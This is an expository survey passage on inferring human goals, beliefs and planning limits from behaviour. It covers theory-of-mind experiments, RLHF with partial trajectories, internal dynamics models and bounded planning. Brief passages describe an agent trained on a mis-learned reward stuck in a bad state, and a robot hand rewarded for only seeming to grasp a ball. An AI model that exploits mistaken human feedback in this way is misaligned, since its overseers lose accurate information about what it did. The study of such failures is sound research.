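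The joint model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. A version in which the student never updates his belief did much worse, at 0.61 and 0.39. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, report a fuller analysis of 73 scenarios with more rivals:

| Model of the onlooker | Desires | Beliefs |
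|---|---|---|
| Joint inference of belief and desire | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from the student's movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The two papers describe the same design and mix of participants, so they probably analyse the same ratings and should not count as independent confirmations.

The last row is awkward for the theory because a simple rule linking movement towards a parking spot with the belief that something is there predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues reply that the rule needed ten fitted weights and its predictions fell into two clusters, with little variation within either. A stronger argument is that only the full model predicted both belief and desire ratings well. Belief ratings also varied more than desire ratings. The 2011 paper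 plausibly suggests that this is because reaching for a glass shows what someone wants, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

In five scenarios, the student took the longer way round a building to look behind it. The model had no rational explanation for this, because the longer route is inefficient whatever he wants and whatever he expects to find. These scenarios produced most of the worst misfits in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out. Adding false beliefs to the catalogue of biases lets the observer explain many more paths, but explaining a person who simply picks a bad route requires adding another bias.

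In another experiment in the 2017 paper, 176 people learned which food carts a hungry person preferred, but not where the carts were, and had to infer each cart's location from the person's route. The joint model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the best rival model. People seem to use this skill to learn facts from others. In the treasure hunt of *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, 206 players could pay a small price to watch a better-informed player. The number of steps they watched correlated at 0.83 with the predictions of a model that infers the other player's goal and stops watching when the next steps would no longer be useful.

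The food-truck figures, like those from the maze study, measure only agreement with onlookers. Baker and colleagues suggest that people probably plan well when they walk towards food, so onlookers who assume good planning get the right answer. They add that onlookers may make the same assumption in settings where people plan badly.

### Sentences, household videos and lost habits

In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people a player who collects keys from closed boxes to reach one of four gems. Participants rated the player's possible goals and sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." A language model translated each sentence into logic, and an inverse planner computed how probable it was given the player's moves. The model's estimates correlated with participants' ratings at 0.93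 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. For a model that expected the player to move straight towards the gem, without fetching keys, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.04. The player always knew what was in the boxes, so the results show that the method can handle statements about belief, but not how well it handles false beliefs.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) included false beliefs in *MMToM-QA*, a set of 600 questions about simulated people searching for things at home, using video and text. One type of question asks what Jennifer thinks is in a cabinet she is about to open, if she wants a cupcake and the cabinet contains none. Another type supplies the belief and asks for the goal. These questions are easier than the noodle problem because only one of the two is unknown. At the time, GPT-4 made large, systematic errors on the test. A Bayesian inverse planner did better, using a smaller language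 model to estimate how likely each action was given a belief and a goal. Language models have since improved. According to *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), they can pass false-belief tasks, though with notable gaps on some. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model similarly in a building task that a person and a robot see from different sides. For each goal the person might have, the model predicts what someone with the person's view would do, then compares this with what the person did.

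A longer record of someone's behaviour can also give clues to what she believes. If she used to eat at a place every week and has stopped going, she may think it has closed. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a neural network that compares a simulated pedestrian's usual destinations with recent ones. All 24 destinations were open, but some pedestrians wrongly believed that up to five were closed. The network was poor at detecting these false beliefs, scoring 33 per cent on a measure that combines the share of them it found with the share of its detections that were correct. Yet removing the belief component changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point, so here too accurate predictions were little evidence that a model had identified beliefs correctly. The training data also included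 what each pedestrian actually believed, which no record of real people would contain. Doering and colleagues accordingly do not claim that behaviour alone is enough to identify beliefs.

### When people compare unfinished paths

An observer can also ask people to choose between two short clips of behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train AI systems, fits a reward function to these choices. The usual model assumes that a person adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to choose the clip with the higher total.

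But a clip usually stops before the story ends. Suppose the diner compares a clip that stops outside the café with one that stops halfway to the noodle shop. Nobody eats in either, so her answer depends on what she expects to happen next, and therefore on $p$ as well as $N$. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add this expectation to the model. The probability that she chooses clip $h$ over clip $h'$ becomes

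$$P(h \text{ over } h')=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t<T} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)-\sum_{t<T'} r(s'_t,a'_t)-V(s'_{T'})\Big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $V$ is the future reward she expects from the state in which a clip stops. $V$ may be wrong. The observer fits $r$ and $V$ separately, so her mistaken expectations have somewhere to go other than the reward.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so she rated every corner highly. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards. Pairs of clips that stop in the same state made learning faster, because $V$ cancels out. For the diner,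 such clips would also have to show the meals, because two routes that stop at the same corner reveal which street she likes but not whether she likes noodles. The simulated people answered exactly according to the formula the method assumed, which real people may not do.

Leaving out $V$ can cause serious errors even when a person's beliefs are correct. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, the usual method learns their $V$, up to a constant, instead of $r$. In their example, an agent can reach a large reward only through an unpleasant intermediate state, and has to wait a long time before it can try again. People rate the intermediate state highly because of where it leads. An agent trained on the learned reward stays in that state permanently, which is the worst possible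 result under the true reward.

People's expectations about what will happen next also depend on how capable they think the agent is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a self-driving car driving well and others a video of one crashing, then asked both groups to choose between faster and more cautious driving. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution. The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video of this kind, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

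It is less clear what people should assume about an agent when they answer, because accurate beliefs do not always give the best results. Dandekar and colleagues trained simulated agents on a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, answers based on its true error rate led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for answers based on the assumption of perfect control. When it moved at random only a tenth of the time, assuming perfect control gave the better result, 3.1 compared with 1.5.

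All these models assume that people see correctly what happens in the clip. In a 2017 experiment, people sometimes rewarded a simulated robot hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such feedback as a judgment of what the person believes happened. The approval then counts in favour of grasping the ball rather than holding the hand in front of it.

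This requires the observer to know what the person believed about each clip, and even then some ambiguity can remain. Suppose she values both a firm grasp and a smooth movement, but in every clip she believes that either both happened or neither did. The observer can then learn from her feedback only what the two are worth together. A clip in which she sees a firm grasp and a jerky movement would let the observer work out the value of each. If the robot can never do one without the other, the ambiguity doesn't matter. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features she believes she has seen span all those that can occur. They accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, and suggest using large AI models to build an approximate description that is flexible enough to include the true one. They leave testing this proposal to future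 work.

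## People who misunderstand what their actions do

A person wants to move a marker along a line from 0 to a target. She can't see the marker until she has finished, so she decides in advance how many times to press a button. She presses it six times, thinking each press moves the marker 1 unit, but each press moves it 2, so the marker ends up at 12.

An observer who assumes that she understands the button infers that her target was at 12, when it was at 6. If the observer doesn't know what step size $u$ she believes the button has, six presses show only that her target is at $6u$. Watching her aim for a second unknown target doesn't reveal $u$. If she presses nine times, the second target is at $9u$, so the observer learns that it is one and a half times as far away as the first, but not where either target is.

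One task with a known target solves the problem. If someone asks her to move the marker to 10 and she presses ten times, she must think each press moves it about 1 unit, so her first target was about 6. The estimate is approximate because she can only press a whole number of times. If she picks the number she thinks will bring the marker closest to the target, ten presses show that $u$ is between 0.95 and 1.05. A hundred presses for a known target at 100 would narrow the range to 0.995–1.005.

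The button-presser is wrong about the transition probabilities, whereas the diner in the last section knew where each step would take her but was wrong about whether a shop was open. The button-presser's *internal dynamics model*, $\hat T(s' \mid s,a)$, is the probability she assigns to each next state $s'$ if she takes action $a$ in state $s$, and it may differ from the real dynamics, $T(s' \mid s,a)$. Researchers usually assume that she plans nearly optimally under $\hat T$, so the Boltzmann formula still describes her choices, but with values computed from $\hat T$ instead of $T$.

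If she could watch the marker, her mistake might never show, because she would press three times, see the marker reach 6 and stop. If the target were 7 and a second button moved the marker back, she would press once more from 6, expecting 7, and find the marker at 8. She would then move it back, again expecting 7, and find it at 6. An observer who assumes that she understands the buttons can explain this only as noise, since 6 and 8 are equally close to the target. Her behavior makes sense if she believes that each press moves the marker by 1 and doesn't learn from what she sees.

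### Learning the misunderstanding first

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) extends the idea of a known target to more complicated tasks. The observer first learns $\hat T$, what the person expects her actions to do, from tasks with known goals, then uses it to interpret her behaviour in tasks with unknown goals. Recording what follows each action would reveal only $T$, what her actions actually do, so the observer has to infer $\hat T$ from which actions she chooses.

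Suppose the observer has watched her do several training tasks and knows the reward function $R_i$ of each task $i$. The method gives each task a *soft Q-function*, $Q_i(s,a)$, which it puts into the Boltzmann formula, with $\beta$ absorbed into the scale of the rewards. The soft Bellman equation then ties these values to her beliefs:

$$Q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big],\qquad V_i(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q_i(s,a)$$

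An action is worth the reward she expects from the next step plus the discounted value of the state she expects to reach. That state's value, $V_i$, is a smoothed version of the best $Q_i$ available there.

Ideally, the observer would find the values and the $\hat T$ that make her actions as probable as possible while satisfying this equation exactly in every state. This is hard to do directly, so Reddy and colleagues turn the equation into a penalty. If $\delta_i(s,a)$ is the difference between its two sides, the method minimises

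$$-\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2$$

where $D_i$ contains the states and actions observed in task $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the policy that follows from $Q_i$. The first term is small when the values fit her actions. The second is small when someone who believed $\hat T$ could hold those values, and the constant $\rho$ sets how much this counts. Without the second term, the observer would learn nothing about her beliefs, because $\hat T$ appears nowhere else. For tasks with continuous positions and speeds, the method checks the equation only at a random sample of states and assumes that she expects one definite outcome from each action.

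Many internal models may fit her behaviour equally well. After a single task, for example, the observer could conclude that she thinks every action leads straight to the target. More tasks rule this out, because each has its own $Q_i$ but they all share one $\hat T$, and she can't believe that the same press leads to several different places. The button example needed only one known target because it had one unknown number. On the street with seven squares and two actions, a policy contains 7 independent probabilities, while an unrestricted internal dynamics model contains 84. Even with known rewards, the observer would need at least 12 tasks to determine all 84. Rawat and Rust use a similar count to explain why behaviour can't reveal both rewards and beliefs without further assumptions.

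Reddy and colleagues also try a prior that keeps her beliefs close to reality:

$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a'}T(s'\mid s,a')\,f(a'\mid s,a)$$

Here $f(a' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that, when she takes action $a$, she intends the effect that $a'$ really has. This model fits someone who has mixed up the left and right buttons. It would exclude the correct explanation of the button-presser's behavior, because no action really moves her marker 1 unit.

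Once the observer has $\hat T$, it can run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on a new task, with $\hat T$ in place of $T$ in the planner. It can also help her without inferring her final goal. Each time she acts, the observer predicts the next state she expects and takes the action that comes closest to producing it. If it could move the marker any distance, it would move the marker 1 unit per press, and six presses would take the marker to 6.

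### Scrambled controls and joint estimation

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. One simulated person confused the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, and another confused them differently in different parts of the grid. With 1,000 demonstrations per training task, the learned models became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. Confusion that was the same everywhere was much easier to learn, and the prior helped with it. The prior had mixed effects when the confusion varied across the grid.

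In another simulation, the person steered a moving point as if it had no inertia and the arrow keys set its speed directly. The keys actually controlled acceleration, so the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The method correctly inferred that the person believed there was no inertia. Reddy and colleagues chose this mistake because a classic psychology experiment found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

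They then tested whether the learned model helps recover rewards, again on the grid with the person whose buttons were mixed up the same way everywhere. They scored each method by training an agent on the inferred rewards and measuring how much true reward it collected. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the person understands the buttons, failed to learn the rewards. With the learned internal model, the same algorithm recovered them accurately. A third method, which estimated the rewards and the internal model together, did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. The two-stage method presumably did better partly because it had also seen the person work towards known goals.

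The third method was a variant of Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics (SERD), which Herman and colleagues introduced in 2016 for a different purpose. They wanted to learn from fewer demonstrations, and they did so by treating an expert's actions as additional evidence about how the world really works. Although their equations have a place for the expert's beliefs, their algorithm and experiments set those beliefs equal to the real dynamics. The variant removed this restriction, which brought back the ambiguity of the button example. (A general impossibility result, which a later section covers, also applies to such joint estimates.)

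Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same ambiguity as in the noodle-shop example: an action alone can't distinguish a truly high reward from a falsely optimistic belief. Their remedy is to maximise the average, over the observed steps, of

$$\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\log\hat T(s'\mid s,a)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy of someone who believes $\hat T$, and $s'$ is the state that really followed. The number $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the observer thinks the person's beliefs are. At zero, the observer accepts any belief that fits the actions. At high values, it favours beliefs that would have predicted what really happened.

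For the button-presser, who saw none of the marker's movements, a high $\lambda$ moves the inferred belief about step size towards 2 and the inferred target towards 12. The prior therefore removes the ambiguity but gives the wrong answer, because it assumes an understanding that she lacks. Economists often go further and assume *rational expectations*, that people's beliefs match the real probabilities exactly, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Wei and colleagues mainly want an agent that performs well after learning from a limited set of expert demonstrations, so a high $\lambda$ makes sense for them. It makes their algorithm plan for the worst case in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, and the resulting agents beat the leading methods of the time on simulated robot-control tasks. Those results are little evidence of how well the method would recover a real misunderstanding.

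### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues also tested their approach on 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave the observer nine tasks with known goals. Each participant played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between participants. The algorithm searched 100 random versions of the game's physics for those under which the unassisted play would have been closest to optimal.

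Without help, people played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and they often crashed. The version of the game that best explained their play ran more slowly than the real one. The helper then used this version to work out where each player expected the craft to go next, and fired the thrusters accordingly. With its help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often. They also rated the game differently, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

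| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All of these differences except the second were statistically significant. The contrast between the first two rows fits the theory, since the unassisted players felt that the game responded to the buttons but didn't do what they intended. The last row suggests that crashes remained common even with help.

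These results are only indirect evidence about what the players believed. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is easier to land for anyone with slow reactions, including someone who understands the physics perfectly. The study compared help with no help, so it can't show whether just slowing the craft would have worked as well. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may instead know the real physics but find it too demanding to plan with, and so use a simpler version. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) turns this idea into an inference problem, in which the observer infers the simplified dynamics a person plans with. Whether a player misunderstands the physics or simplifies it may not matter for a helper, but a physics lesson would help only a player who misunderstands it.

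It is also unclear how well the method recovers real people's goals, because the study tested reward inference only on simulated people. In practice, the method needs training tasks with known rewards, because Reddy and colleagues found that the correct internal model was usually too difficult to learn without them. They report that the internal models in their continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and they expect larger models to need better ways of ruling out wrong answers.

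The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it awkward, but not for a beginner. Suppose the button-presser makes four attempts to reach a known target at 10, sees where the marker lands after each one, and uses 10, 7, 6 and then 5 presses. Her believed step size has risen from about 1 to about 2, so no single value fits all four attempts. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) replaces the fixed belief with a starting belief and a rule for how it changes, and estimates both from a person's first attempts at controlling a robot.

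### Steering, serving and moving a cursor

When the experimenter sets the goal, errors are more direct evidence of what people believe about their actions. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, 15 people used a joystick to steer through a virtual landscape to a spot they had seen only briefly. The controls varied from trial to trial between responsive, like a car on a dry road, and sluggish, like a car on ice. Participants got no feedback on how close they came. For a target at a given distance, they tended to travel further when the controls were sluggish, so they had not fully adjusted to the change.

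The researchers modelled each person's belief about the controls as a compromise between a fixed expectation and the true setting. They then replayed the person's joystick movements with the believed setting to find where she would have thought she was stopping. These imagined stopping points no longer depended on how sluggish the controls were. This was partly because the researchers had chosen the model's parameters to make the leftover errors small. But the model had only two parameters for each type of sensory information, and it fitted better than several rival explanations, including one in which people carried over their estimate from an earlier trial.

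The size of the misunderstanding depended on what people could sense. When they steered in darkness and could feel only the motion of their seat, the average fitted values imply that the true setting had about 8 per cent of the weight in their estimate, and their fixed expectation had the rest. When they could see the ground moving past, the true setting had about half the weight. An observer might therefore need to assume that the same person has different internal models in fog and in daylight.

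Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues assume that a server cares only about winning the game. Under that assumption, an observer can use the directions in which players serve at each score to infer how they think each direction affects their chance of winning, as long as the observer also restricts the form those beliefs can take.

Even when the goal is known, behaviour sometimes contains too little information to show what someone believes their actions do. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) trained two monkeys to move a cursor to targets using signals from their brains. They had chosen the rule that turned brain activity into cursor movement, so they knew it exactly. They then looked for the monkey's own version of the rule, under which its brain activity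 would have sent the cursor straight to the target. Differences between the two rules explained about 65 per cent of the cursor's errors on trials they had not used to fit the model. Some roundabout paths made sense as direct attempts to reach the target under the monkey's mistaken rule.

The researchers needed dozens of brain signals to find this. When they fitted the same kind of model to the cursor's movements alone, it didn't explain the errors. Many different patterns of brain activity produce the same movement under the real rule but different movements under the rule the monkey assumed, so the cursor's path doesn't show much of what the monkey was trying to do. An observer who sees only joystick movements or button presses may face the same problem if the person's intentions vary in ways that the controls don't record.

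### Inverse rational control

*Inverse rational control*, a method from neuroscience, uses an animal's behaviour to estimate how it thinks a task works and how much it dislikes effort. The method assumes that the animal acts optimally given its own understanding of the task, including how the world changes, what its actions do and how reliable its senses are. The animal may also be unsure of the current state, so the method combines an internal dynamics model with the changing beliefs described in the last section.

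*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tests its method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether there is any inside. The animal loses 0.3 units of food each time it presses a button to open a box, and 0.2 for each step between the boxes. It is wrong about the rates at which food appears and disappears. For example, it assumes that food appears in the first box, when that box is empty, with a probability of 0.20 per step, but the true figure is 0.15.

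The method approximately recovered the animal's beliefs and costs from 5,000 steps of behaviour. It alternated between estimating what the animal believed at each moment and adjusting the assumed rates and costs to make its actions more probable. The estimates overstated the animal's optimism about finding food, which would have made it open the boxes too often, but they also overstated the cost of pressing the button, which would have made it open them less. These errors partly cancelled out, and a second simulated animal with the estimated values behaved much like the first.

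Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to continuous movement. In their task, a "firefly" flashes briefly on a virtual plain, and the animal has to steer to that spot and stop. Because working out the best behaviour separately for each possible set of beliefs would take too long, they trained one neural network that takes the beliefs and preferences as an input and acts well under any of them. They then searched for the input that best matched the observed behaviour. The experimenter can't know exactly what the animal saw, so the method averages over many possibilities. With 500 fireflies, it closely recovered the parameters of simulated animals. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) linked such estimates to neural activity, though only in an artificial neural network trained on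 a version of the food-box task.

Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, reported the first use of the method on experimental data. The fitted model captured how monkeys behaved in the firefly task. It indicated that a monkey changed how much it relied on its senses when the controls behaved unexpectedly, and that it valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. The monkey may have really preferred the targets straight ahead, or it may have avoided the others because it expected its turns to go wrong. Offering larger rewards for targets to the side would not show which explanation is right, because the monkey would become more willing to turn in either case. Making turns more reliable, and giving the monkey time to learn this, would change its choices only if it had expected its turns to go wrong.

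## People who plan only so far

Someone who knows the facts and understands her actions can still choose badly because she doesn't think far enough. Researchers often call this *myopia*, but the word covers several limits. She may ignore any reward more than a few steps away. She may look far ahead but forget that she will learn something on the way. She may stop searching for a plan before she finds a good one, or plan carefully but leave out part of the situation. An observer who assumes the wrong limit can misjudge what she wants.

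### A reward beyond the horizon

A *planning horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a planner considers. A textbook section, artint.info's *Agent Design Space*, gives the example of a doctor who plans two stages, a test and then a treatment. It calls a planner that looks only one step ahead greedy or myopic. With a horizon of $h$ steps, the value of an action is

$$Q_h(s,a)=R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q_{h-1}(s',a')\big],\qquad Q_0=0$$

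so anything that happens after step $h$ counts as zero. Evans and Goodman's 2015 workshop paper modelled short-sighted people in this way, according to Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

Suppose a woman stands at a fork and can't turn back once she has chosen a road. The left road leads to a reward of 3 in two steps, and the right road leads to a reward of 10 in five. Her horizon is three steps, so she values the left road at 3 and the right road at 0. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, she goes left 95 per cent of the time.

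Now suppose the observer knows about the reward of 3 but thinks the far reward is equally likely to be 1 or 10. If the observer knows her horizon, the probability of 10 stays at 50 per cent however many times she goes left, because she would go left just as often whatever the far reward was worth. An observer who assumes that she looks all the way ahead would expect her to go left 88 per cent of the time if the far reward were 1, but less than once in a thousand times if it were 10. After seeing her go left once, this observer puts the probability of 10 at about 0.1 per cent.

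The observer who knows her horizon can learn more by watching her somewhere else. At a fork where both rewards are within three steps, one choice of the uncertain reward would raise the probability that it is 10 from 50 to 89 per cent. (In some settings short-sighted behaviour is more informative than far-sighted behaviour, as a later section describes.)

A short horizon is easy to confuse with impatience. An exponential discounter also goes left if her $\gamma$ is below about 0.67, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ she switches to the right road once the far reward exceeds 24. A planner with a horizon of three goes left however large that reward is. A hyperbolic discounter would go right, noise aside. However large $k$ is, she discounts a reward five steps away by at most 2.5 times as much as one two steps away, and 10 is more than 2.5 times 3.

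### Failing to foresee one's own learning

A person may count every future reward and still undervalue gathering information. The online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan treats this as a separate kind of myopia. The person learns normally from what she sees, but when she plans, she assumes she will keep acting on her current beliefs.

Suppose she has ten lunches ahead of her. A meal at her usual café is worth 5 to her. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the new noodle bar is good and a meal there is worth 8, and a 60 per cent chance that it is poor and a meal is worth 2. One visit is therefore worth 4.4 on average, less than a meal at the café. But if she tries the noodle bar on the first day and likes it, she can go back nine times. The ten lunches are therefore worth 60.2 on average if she starts with the noodle bar, and 50 if she always goes to the café. If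 she doesn't foresee that she might go back, she values starting with the noodle bar at only $4.4 + 9 \times 5 = 49.4$, so she never tries it.

An observer who knows everything except how much she likes good noodles could easily underestimate it. Someone who foresaw her own learning would try the noodle bar if a good meal there were worth more than about 5.5 to her. An observer who assumes she has this foresight therefore concludes that the meal is worth less than 5.5, hardly more than lunch at the café. An observer with the right model of her planning concludes only that it is worth less than 9.5, which is consistent with the true value of 8.

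A woman who looked only one lunch ahead would also stay at the café. To tell her apart from a woman who plans for all ten lunches, the observer needs a choice that involves waiting but no learning. If the café sold a card for 6 that took 1 off the price of each lunch, only the woman who plans for all ten would buy it.

### Searching for a plan with a limited budget

The horizon model works poorly for tasks whose only reward comes at the end. If someone in a large maze could plan only three steps ahead, every direction would look equally worthless until she was within three steps of the exit, so she would wander at random. But people in mazes usually head roughly the right way and then run into a wall.

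Zhi-Xuan and colleagues limit how much a planner searches. They reason that it is often sensible to form a partial plan, carry it out and then think again, because planning everything in advance takes too much effort. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski take a similar view of people who use computer systems. They model behaviour that looks irrational as a rational choice by someone with limited mental capacity and biased beliefs.

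The planner first draws a *search budget*, the number of states it will examine before it acts, from a negative binomial distribution. This distribution describes a person who may lose patience after each state she examines. She keeps her patience with probability $q$ each time and stops once she has lost it $r$ times. With the experiments' main settings, $r = 2$ and $q = 0.95$, the average budget is 38 states. About 3 per cent of budgets are below 5 and about 3 per cent are above 100.

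The planner then spends its budget on a noisy version of *A\* search*, a standard method for finding short routes. A\* gives each state $s$ the score

$$f(s,g)=c(s)+h(s,g)$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting there and $h(s,g)$ is a quick estimate, called a *heuristic*, of how far it then is to the goal $g$. In a maze, the heuristic might be the distance as if there were no locked doors. Ordinary A\* always examines the state with the lowest score next. The noisy version picks each candidate with a probability proportional to $\exp(-f(s,g)/\nu)$. If two candidates differ in score by 1, it picks the worse one 12 per cent of the time when the noise $\nu$ is 0.5, but almost never when $\nu$ is 0.1.

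When the budget runs out, the route to the last state the planner selected becomes its partial plan. The planner follows this plan until it ends or something unexpected happens, then draws a new budget and searches again. A mistake can therefore last for many steps, whereas in the Boltzmann model each action can go wrong independently of the others.

The observer sees states $o_1,\dots,o_t$, possibly with some errors, but not the plans. In a world where each action has a definite effect, the probability of a goal is

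$$P(g\mid o_{1:t})\;\propto\;P(g)\sum_{p_{1:t}}\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(p_i\mid s_i,p_{i-1},g)\,P(o_i\mid s_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the plan at step $i$ and $s_i$ is the state to which the plans so far have led. There are far too many possible sequences of plans to add up. The method, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, approximates the sum with a *particle filter*, a collection of guesses that it updates as evidence arrives:

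1. Draw a set of goals from the prior. Each one, together with a simulated sequence of partial plans for reaching it, is a particle.
2. At each new step, move every particle along its plan. Run the noisy search again only for particles whose plans have run out or gone off course.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of what the observer has just seen. In the experiments, a particle whose predicted position was one square out lost weight by a factor of about 3,000.
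4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, replace the collection with copies of the successful ones.
5. For difficult cases, alter some particles, either by proposing a goal close to where the person is now or by planning again from the point where the simulated path left the real one.

The estimated probability of a goal is then the sum of the weights of the particles with that goal. The observer doesn't have to work out in advance the best way to reach every goal, because it plans only as far ahead as the person might have planned.

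### What a wasted key reveals

One of the test mazes contains a red, a yellow and a blue gem. Two locked doors block the way to the blue gem, and each key opens one door and then disappears. A figure picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze. It then opens the first of the blue gem's doors and gets stuck at the second.

Most people would say that it wanted the blue gem. Sequential Inverse Plan Search inferred the same goal, because a planner whose heuristic ignores doors will favour squares near the blue gem and may stop searching before it finds that one key isn't enough. If a planner has to examine 30 states to find this out, then with the settings above it will stop too soon 46 per cent of the time. If someone who wanted the yellow gem would open that door by mistake only one time in a hundred, seeing the key wasted multiplies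 the odds of blue over yellow by 46.

The Boltzmann observer gave the red gem the highest probability. Under its model, someone who wants the blue gem and knows the whole maze would hardly ever use the key in a way that puts that gem out of reach. Once the key was gone, this observer's estimates stopped changing, because no gem was reachable and its model made every move equally likely. Another method, which compares the length of a person's path with that of the best possible path, eventually gave all three gems equal probability, although it had already ruled out the red one.

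Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed such paths themselves and showed ten of them, six with detours or failures, to fewer than ten people. The participants' guesses about the goal correlated at 0.89 with the estimates from Sequential Inverse Plan Search and at 0.51 with those from the Boltzmann observer.

### Accuracy, speed and wrong settings

They also measured accuracy on simulated behaviour in four tasks, some of it from perfect planners and some from the limited planner that the method assumes. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of the path, and the average computing time per observed step.

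| Task | Possible goals | Plan search, correct | Boltzmann, correct | Plan search, seconds | Boltzmann, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

In the gem and server tasks, the Boltzmann observer did no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about how people plan, because the observer has to calculate the value of every state for every goal, and in these large tasks the calculation hadn't converged even after 250,000 updates. A version that was given the paths in advance, which identified the relevant states, was right in 80 to 100 per cent of cases and did slightly better than plan search in all three of the larger tasks. The timings are also rough, because the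 methods ran in different programming languages on different computers.

The results are good evidence that plan search saves computation, but weaker evidence that it models limited planners better, since most of the tasks had no irreversible mistakes like the wasted key.

Some further tests gave the observer wrong settings. In the gem task, when the simulated planner had an average budget of 8 states, the observer was right 73 per cent of the time if it used the correct value of $q$ and 53 per cent if it assumed an average budget of 38. Assuming the wrong heuristic reduced accuracy more. In the block task, when the simulated planner used a good estimate of distance, the observer was right 77 per cent of the time if it assumed the same estimate and 33 per cent if it assumed that the planner only counted the missing parts of the goal. An observer may therefore need to know what looks promising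 to a person as well as how long she searches.

The researchers also tested the method on the behaviour of five people. They told them which gem to collect or which word to spell, so they could check the inferred goals. The method ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time for gems and 73 per cent for words, compared with 33 and 20 per cent for guessing. The researchers didn't report how a Boltzmann observer did on the same behaviour, so the test doesn't show how much the model of limited planning helped.

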